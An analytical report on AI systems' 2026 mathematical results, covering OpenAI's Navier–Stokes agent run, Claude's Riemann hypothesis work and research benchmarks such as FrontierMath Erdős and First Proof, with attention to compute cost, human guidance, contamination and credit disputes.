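Finding the formulas is much harder. Even a search limited to three-dimensional maps of degree 5 or less, with every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1, would have about 10⁸⁰ candidates, because each map has 168 coefficients. Tao noted in July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that brute force would have been very unlikely to find this counterexample. The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests that the model combined learned intuition with extensive computational search.

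The essay does not describe Alpöge's prompts, the number of attempts or the computing used. These details cannot be inferred from the counterexample, because the formulas would look the same whether Fable found them on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, and whether or not Alpöge had suggested what kind of map to try.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to a moving fluid, treating it as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Such unlimited growth is called a singularity, or blow-up. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer described a real fluid.

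The Clay Institute's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would settle it. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D require a proof that the flow can blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D.

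Even with a force allowed, the problem is hard because the force must stay smooth. A mathematician could write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equations and define the force as whatever balances them, but for most such flows that force would become infinite too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner and longer as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

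The energy also has to stay finite, which is possible because the fast region shrinks. As a rough illustration, if a region halves in width in every direction while its speed doubles, the energy per unit volume rises fourfold but the volume falls eightfold, so the region's energy halves.

### How OpenAI organised the agents

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They launched the model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others they considered important.

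The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others looked for a blow-up.

OpenAI also gave the system some problems it expected to be easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and constructed a blow-up with no outside force. This surprised the researchers and led them to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

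The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and put them into new prompts. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing this process to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups." The group that found the proof had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents working at once.

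Giving the groups different instructions and keeping them apart at first makes them less likely to fail in the same way. Sharing their findings later lets one group use another's partial success. Because the agents built on one another's work, the run of 10,000 agents is closer to a single very large attempt than to 10,000 separate ones, and the pass@k formula does not apply to it.

Anthropic divided the work more rigidly in a Lean project that began on 7 August. Each unit of work was a "card" containing a single theorem statement, placed in a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. Once a proof was accepted, it was added to the card. The finished work had 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. A shared graph lets agents work on separate theorems without following long conversations, but it works best when someone can list the steps in advance. OpenAI's agents had no such list,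 and they also had to work out which answer to prove.

### What the run cost and which problems it failed

The agents reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, including about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives said solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

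Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. OpenAI's own expenses may have been lower, since a public price normally includes a margin. They may also have been higher, because the model was more capable than Astra and these figures leave out the tokens that agents read, which were numerous given the 2.7 million messages sent during the Navier–Stokes work.

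The $6.5 million also leaves out spending on the other problems, which used more than half of the output. Based on the full $15 million, the cost per solution is $15 million if only the one solved Millennium problem counts, or $7.5 million if the Euler result counts as a second success.

Six Millennium problems were open when the run began. OpenAI announced no solution to the five other than Navier–Stokes: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem. It also did not list the remaining problems it tried, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate for the whole run. One in six would be a poor estimate of the model's ability on Millennium problems, because the researchers ended the other five attempts early, taking agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The model might have made more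 progress on those five with the resources Navier–Stokes received.

Astra may have done some new mathematics during the 17 hours counted as formalisation, not only during the 88 counted as discovery. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not confirm every step of the written argument.

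### Knowing that a solution may exist

OpenAI launched the run because of a false rumour, which was actually about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem that is not on the Millennium list. The rumour still affected the result because it led OpenAI to believe that the problems were worth a large amount of computing.

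Suppose, for example, that a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance its model can solve a problem, and that a $15 million run will find the solution if it can. The company should then expect to spend $750 million per solution, which few companies would approve. If a rumour raises the company's estimate to 50 percent, the expected cost falls to $30 million, even though the model hasn't changed.

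Willison compares this to computer security, where the researcher Anil Madhavapeddy has observed that a rumour of a bug can now be enough to find it. Someone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can set agents to look for it. Willison asks whether news of an unpublished proof will set off a similar race in mathematics.

Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false is an even stronger hint, because a proof and a disproof often require different skills. Most mathematicians expected the unit distance conjecture to be true and tried to prove it. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argues that a specialist in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. Such specialists had no particular reason to work on the problem.

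OpenAI did not need to know the direction in advance, since it assigned the two answers to different groups. But mathematicians already had some idea. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, reports that many specialists had said over the years that blow-up was the more likely answer. The agents' own blow-up for Euler was further evidence. On 3 September, while OpenAI's agents were still running, Tao wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes was increasingly realistic.

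OpenAI's announcement describes the prompts but does not reproduce them, so it is unclear whether the agents were also told that a solution might exist. Such wording can matter, as Barreto and Price found with their Erdős prompts.

### Buckmaster's questions and OpenAI's answers

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working for about a year on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao explains it, the method builds a solution in layers by adding small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and then the next layer begins. Previous versions of the method required a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, to make it work with a smooth force.

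According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations. They verified it in Lean and began rewriting the model's argument so that people could read it. Buckmaster wanted to spend weeks on this, but he and Alpöge released the work early, shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI researchers told him on 6 September about their proof for Navier–Stokes with an outside force. This worried him because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same route to the Millennium problem, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He says the researchers first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, but he learned during the conversation that a whole team had been involved and had tried several things, including easier problems. OpenAI's published account also describes these steps.

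He asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. In a passage quoted by Willison, he writes that he was eventually told it had been in the past few days, after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, where they had put all their drafts. OpenAI's researchers told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer.

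OpenAI and Buckmaster also disagreed about credit. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster refused. He has said he is not accusing anyone and does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

OpenAI agrees that it began its effort because of the rumour. It says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is "unlikely" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also says that it offered the pair a simultaneous release because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and that it offered to show them all of its prompts. It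 recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations. Part of the company's account fits the mathematics well. OpenAI had given every official version of the problem to some group of agents, so they would have worked on versions with a force even if nobody had heard of Buckmaster's approach. The agents' Euler solution used no force, so they could not have copied it from a proof that depends on one. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly.

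It remains unclear whether the pair's drafts contributed to the new model's training. Their breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI began training it, so the dates do not rule this out. Such contamination would be unusual, because the drafts were unpublished work by people using OpenAI's own product, and outsiders cannot search for them. If the drafts did help, the 88-hour figure omits part of a year's work by two experts.

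On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had gone on to prove, with heavy use of AI, a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one exists nearby. Tao says specialists had expected this approach to be one way to solve the problem. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. Tao's post gives no compute figures, so it is impossible to tell whether their expertise made the proof take less compute than OpenAI's.

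### Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

At least two AI attempts at the Riemann hypothesis failed before Alpöge's proof. One was part of OpenAI's September run. Another was made at Anthropic, which published an unusually detailed account of it in August.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

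The second attempt improved a related result but did not prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent by combining recent work by several mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Subagents then looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch.

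Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, a doubt that may have come from training data about how hard such problems are. A report covering only the final session would have omitted 650 failed ideas and a person's request to try again.

Experts became involved after Claude had found the result. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, studied the proof and explained how it related to earlier work. Two outside specialists examined the paper, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Anthropic also released detailed transcripts, so others can see what Sumner contributed.

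The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. At the price Willison used for OpenAI's run, that would cost about $1,550. OpenAI's agents produced about 4,200 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

### Alpöge's guidance in November

Anthropic did not expect the techniques from August to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline instead starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis also came out on 6 October. Unlike other recent AI proofs, that result had been worked through by human experts by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Anthropic's success therefore relied partly on a competitor's published work.

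Stepanov's method proves a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero several times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, can have at most 100 single zeros but only 20 fivefold ones, so repeated zeros give a tighter limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

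In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas from a much simpler "toy setting". He guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, where he and Claude considered chains of theta lifts. These operations turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift would imitate a repeated zero. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

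By this account, Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and chose where to apply them, and Claude supplied many of the steps that made them work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Torres cites an earlier Quanta report that contrasted months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The contrast is reasonable, but Alpöge is the main source for how the work was divided. A better test would be to give the same model the problem without his suggestions, just as Huang and Yang removed their olympiad hints.

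Tao says Alpöge used an internal model. Neither Tao nor Torres gives the number of agents, the token count or the cost, so the November row below is incomplete.

| Effort | Human direction | Agents at once | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | a team chose problems, moved agents and passed on findings | about 10,000 | 130 billion |
| Riemann, August (unsolved) | a non-mathematician gave encouragement | about 60 | 31 million |
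| Riemann, November | a number theorist supplied ideas and chose the setting | no figure | no figure |

The names on the papers do little to fill such gaps. OpenAI has published its results under its own name since August, without naming individuals. Anthropic has named its model as an author, though the August paper by Claude states that Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. Nobody could therefore have selected it after seeing what the models could solve, whereas with earlier results people could wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This does not show how many attempts the proof took.

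### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. According to Torres, he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a full check on University of Waterloo computers. Every file compiled, and the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it proved the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's library.

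The number of lines roughly indicates the minimum computing required. If Claude wrote every line itself, at about ten tokens a line, the final text alone would take 170 million output tokens, more than five times the total for the August attempt. That figure excludes reasoning, failed ideas and discarded drafts. However, software can generate repetitive Lean code, so the true minimum could be lower.

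The length is a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needs. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter. It proves the same five theorems and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Understanding the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's note, and one said the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge's record as a number theorist also set his announcement apart from the many false proofs that appear each year.

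This makes it hard to judge how original the proof is. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI was good at recombining known ideas but had not developed a substantial new theory. Alpöge describes some of the ideas in the November proof as new, while Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Both could be right. Mathematicians will need to understand the proof before they can say how much of it is new.

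### DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra proof

In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano (*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

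"Guided" can describe very different contributions. Claude's August paper uses the word for Sumner, who mostly sent encouragement, while Alpöge uses it for leading Claude to the setting where the proof worked. Pagano is a number theorist and could have done much more than Sumner, but expertise alone does not show what Pagano contributed. The prompts, including their mathematical suggestions, would help show this, as would a record of when Pagano redirected the agents and what they had been trying before.

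## Tests with a fixed problem set and budget

When a company tries a famous problem, it decides how long to keep going, when a person should step in and whether to publish. In a fixed test, the organisers settle these matters before any model starts, and they report failures as well as successes. Two projects ran such tests on research mathematics in 2026. In one, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open conjectures that Thomas Bloom had selected, and in the other it solved 7 of 10 problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published.

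### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, the institute behind the original FrontierMath. From the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, he picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This standard partly addressed his own complaint that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure. According to Epoch AI, he roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by then.

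The selection reflects one mathematician's taste, and some of the 68 conjectures are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so a single new idea might settle several of them. Three others all concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. That number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each value.

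Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and works in a container with no network access. It has a command line, Lean and its mathematics library, computer algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can start subagents, keep notes and check its remaining time and money. The attempt ends when the model proves or disproves the conjecture, or when it has used $300 or 72 hours. Nobody gives it hints, and the code for the set-up is public. In Adamczewski's earlier test on integer sequences, neither the subagents nor the library of papers improved accuracy, so the scaffolding probably contributes little.

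A second container runs comparator, the strict Lean checker, and only proofs that pass it count. Of the 68 formal statements, volunteers had already written 50 for Formal Conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI warned at the launch that these might still contain errors and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

### Two solutions for about $20,000

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

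Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 in 15 hours, at a cost of $218. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very nearly two-colourable. Astra showed that if the pieces are close enough to two-colourable, three colours are always enough.

Astra's work on Problem 126 cost $247 and took 16 hours. The problem concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, the old bound is about 14 and the new one is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

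The two successful attempts cost $233 on average. With $300 for each of the 66 failures, the total is about $20,300, or just over $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom think this may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. Counting only the successful attempts would have understated the cost per solution by a factor of more than 40.

### The result that a pricing correction removed

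Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the official score does not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and kept only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices, which excluded the $405 disproof of problem 1. With it, Astra would have scored 4.4 percent.

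The excluded result may be the most notable of the three. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers is never below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For {3, 5, 6, 7} the fraction is 7/16, and mathematicians had found larger sets that reduced it to 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as desired. Bloom thinks this was probably the oldest open Erdős problem.

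The correction cannot quite recreate a $300 run, because when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had shown the money running out, Astra might have rushed to finish a proof or dropped a promising approach too early. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this flaw because the alternative was to discard the run.

The mistake also gives a rough idea of what a larger budget achieves. At the true prices, the whole run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions. Raising the limit from $300 to around $560 therefore added one solution for about $17,000, more than the average cost of the other two.

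### What repeated attempts add

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Within $200 | Within $300 | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 4 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
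| 126 | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | $617 |

Luck seems to have had little effect on the official score. Every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300, and every success on the other three problems cost more than that. A second run with the same limit would probably have solved the same two conjectures. Luck did affect the cost, since the most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. With a limit of $100, only two of the six attempts at that problem would have succeeded, and Astra could easily have scored zero.

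Astra's success rate on 68 other problems of the same standard is much less certain. If Bloom's selection were a random sample of such problems, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.4 to 10 percent. The cost per solution could then range from about $3,000 to more than $80,000.

The repeated attempts also show how much the pass@k formula can overestimate success on a real set of problems. If the success rates in the table are Astra's true rates, and it can never solve the other 63 conjectures, one attempt at each of the 68 would solve 3.2 on average, or 4.7 percent. The next table compares what the formula predicts from that average with what the individual rates imply.

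| Attempts per conjecture | Solved, by the formula | Solved, from individual rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 25.8 | 5.0 |

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) found the same thing in a larger and more regular experiment, which tested models on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 45 in its first run and 72 across five runs. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, five runs would have solved about 180.

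Astra may still be able to solve some of its 63 unsolved conjectures. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, or about three each, and all failed. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 30 percent of the time, so three failures are weak evidence that it can't solve a particular conjecture. The 172 failures together are stronger evidence that its average success rate is low, because a rate of 1.7 percent would have given a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

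These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 per solution. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $5,000, so about 98 percent of the money went on failed ones. Because the attempts had different budgets and settings, the success rates in the table reflect spending as well as luck. Adamczewski and Bloom do not treat these rates as benchmark scores, and they would like someone to measure systematically how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

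Bloom also checked whether Astra kept finding the same proof. On a first reading, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Recall of a single forgotten paper would not easily explain several distinct arguments for one result, though each argument may still recombine known techniques.

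### What the Lean requirement costs

A model can find a correct argument and still fail this test, because it also has to write the argument in Lean within the same budget. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relies on. At ten tokens a line and Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, writing those lines once would cost $600, which exceeds the test's budget even without the cost of finding the proof.

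The benchmark may therefore favour problems with elementary solutions. Astra's arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and its proof of problem 548, which says that a network with enough connections contains every tree of a given size, is surprisingly short. Bloom considers the solution to problem 571 the hardest of the five to understand, and the one successful attempt at that problem cost $617. Five cases can only suggest a pattern, but a low score on the benchmark is stronger evidence that a model can't produce complete formal proofs cheaply than that it is weak at mathematics.

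The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often regard such a result as the final answer to a question. The benchmark supplies the questions, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover what a crucial lemma should say than to prove it.

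Astra scored higher on another test of open problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) covers 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and evaluators judged that Astra solved 14 percent of them on average. Every other model configuration scored below 8 percent. The problems were different and the evaluators had no reference solutions, so Astra's higher score may reflect easier problems or less strict marking rather than an improvement in the model.

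FrontierMath Erdős will also become harder to interpret as people solve its problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, 17 of the 68 have been solved since August, with or without AI. These were not solved under a fixed budget, so the total is not comparable with the two Astra solved. Later models may have been trained on those 17 solutions. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare such models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended, which could leave as few as 51.

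### First Proof in February 2026

First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, avoids contamination by using problems from mathematicians' current research that already have short, unpublished proofs. The organisers therefore know that every problem is solvable and roughly how hard it was for a person. They released the first ten problems on 5 February and the solutions nine days later.

In this round, entrants ran their own systems. The rules banned mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models.

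*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

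The model also changed during the test because OpenAI was still training it. It solved problems 9 and 10 early, then problem 6, then problem 4 two days later. A later version may have solved problem 4 because it was better, because people had learned which strategies to suggest, or because it had another try.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI withdrew its claim for problem 2 after the organisers and other mathematicians examined the proof, which left "at least five". In the organisers' own tests, language models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, and one of those closely matched an existing proof. OpenAI's higher count could be due to its stronger model or to what its staff did, and the results of the February round can't be used to separate these effects.

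### The second round

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work AI had done alone. They therefore kept the same type of problem but changed almost everything else.

| | February | May and June |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | entrants | organisers |
| Models | any, including internal ones | publicly available ones |
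| Attempts | no limit during the week | one run of up to 24 hours |
| Human help | prohibited but not monitored | none during the run |
| Spending | no common record | logged for each problem |
| Grading | informal online discussion | two or three expert referees per proof |

In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three harnesses from university teams. They copied each team's code to a fresh machine, gave it the ten problems and collected the output. Thirty referees then graded 39 anonymous proofs rather than 40, because one harness produced no answer to problem 6. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

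That figure combines the results of four systems and, as *From Solvers to Research* notes, is not a 70 percent score for any one of them. The four runs cost about $9,100 in total, or $1,300 for each of the seven problems.

The organisers fixed the time but not the spending, so the amount of work behind one attempt could vary widely. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt cost $10 and an attempt by a harness called ProofCouncil cost $951, but neither solved it. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, reports that the harness passed on six of the nine problems the team analysed and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on four. ProofCouncil's two rejected proofs cost $1,272, slightly more than the $1,240 for its six passes, even though the test's ten problems were all solvable.

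Screening made the problems harder than a typical set of short research questions. Before the test, the contributors gave each candidate problem to several public models for up to 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The screening did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but did include closely related models, so its score probably understates how often it would solve an unscreened problem.

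Keeping the solutions private did not fully prevent contamination. For problem 2, Richard Schwartz adapted his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands so that the theorem could not be applied directly. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who did not know it might need years. Three systems passed by translating the published proof, and some reused his labels without crediting him.

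On other problems, the systems found their own approaches. Problem 5, about random processes, had taken a group of mathematicians four to five weeks. One system solved it with a different method, which impressed the referees.

A proof could also pass despite faults, because the organisers told referees to pass any comprehensible, correct proof, however bad its exposition or citations. Some judgements were close. To build a benchmark of proof-checking, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which referees agreed, which left 16 of the 39.

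### Seven problems for $36

In October, First Proof ran a third round with ten new problems, no human input, and negative marks to discourage wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for a total of $36, and that a new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

| Round | Single query to OpenAI's model | ProofCouncil | Extra cost per additional problem |
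|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 4 of 9 analysed, $117 in total | 6 of 9 analysed, $3,186 in total | about $1,500 |
| October | 7 of 10, $36 in total | 9 of 10, $1,888 in total | about $930 |

(First Proof's October announcement says that both systems solved two more problems than before, which implies seven and five in the earlier round. The difference between them is two on either count.)

The problems and marking changed between rounds, so the table does not measure progress precisely. Within each round, the comparison is fair on problems and human help, and it shows that ProofCouncil's scaffolding and extra computing raised the score. Each additional problem it solved cost far more than those the plain model had solved. In October, the seven problems Astra solved cost about $5 each.

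More scaffolding does not always help. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for all five systems. Anthropic's harness, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five. Under the new marking, declining carried no penalty, whereas a wrong proof could lose points and would have taken up the referees' time. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, at a cost of about $2,000.

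Astra spent $36 for seven problems on First Proof but needed roughly $20,000 for two on FrontierMath Erdős. Neither test allowed human help. First Proof accepts proofs in prose, and Astra could search the web there. The First Proof problems have known proofs of at most 12 pages, whereas specialists had failed for decades to solve most of Bloom's problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which might have no short proof.

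## How the inputs compare and how they change the reading

Readers can compare GPT-6 Astra's scores on First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős because the organisers recorded attempts, spending and failures. Few other headline results have such complete records. In the table, "not given" means no public figure or description is known.

| Case | Compute or cost | Attempts | Scaffolding | Checker | Who chose the problems | Who filtered the output | Attempted set | Undisclosed |
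|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, Dec 2024 | not given | not given | not given | answer-marking program | Epoch AI's mathematicians | not given | 180 problems | compute, attempts, software |
| OpenAI and Google olympiad golds, July 2025 | not given | not given | parallel thinking (Google) | former medallists; olympiad coordinators | olympiad | not given | 6 problems | compute, number of drafts |
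| Seed-Prover, July 2025 | three days, then four more | possibly over a million drafts on a hard problem | lemma search, revision | Lean | olympiad | Lean | 6 problems | hardware, cost |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | mostly not given | thousands of model calls | evolutionary loop | evaluators | mathematicians | evaluators, then mathematicians | over 50, then 67 | total compute |
| Aletheia, Dec 2025 | eight days | one run over the list | prove, check, revise | model, then people | Bloom's list | model, then mathematicians | 700 problems | expert hours |
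| AlphaProof Nexus, 2026 | a few hundred dollars per problem | up to 3,000 episodes each | ranked partial proofs | Lean | volunteers who wrote the statements | Lean, then specialists | 353 statements | exact total |
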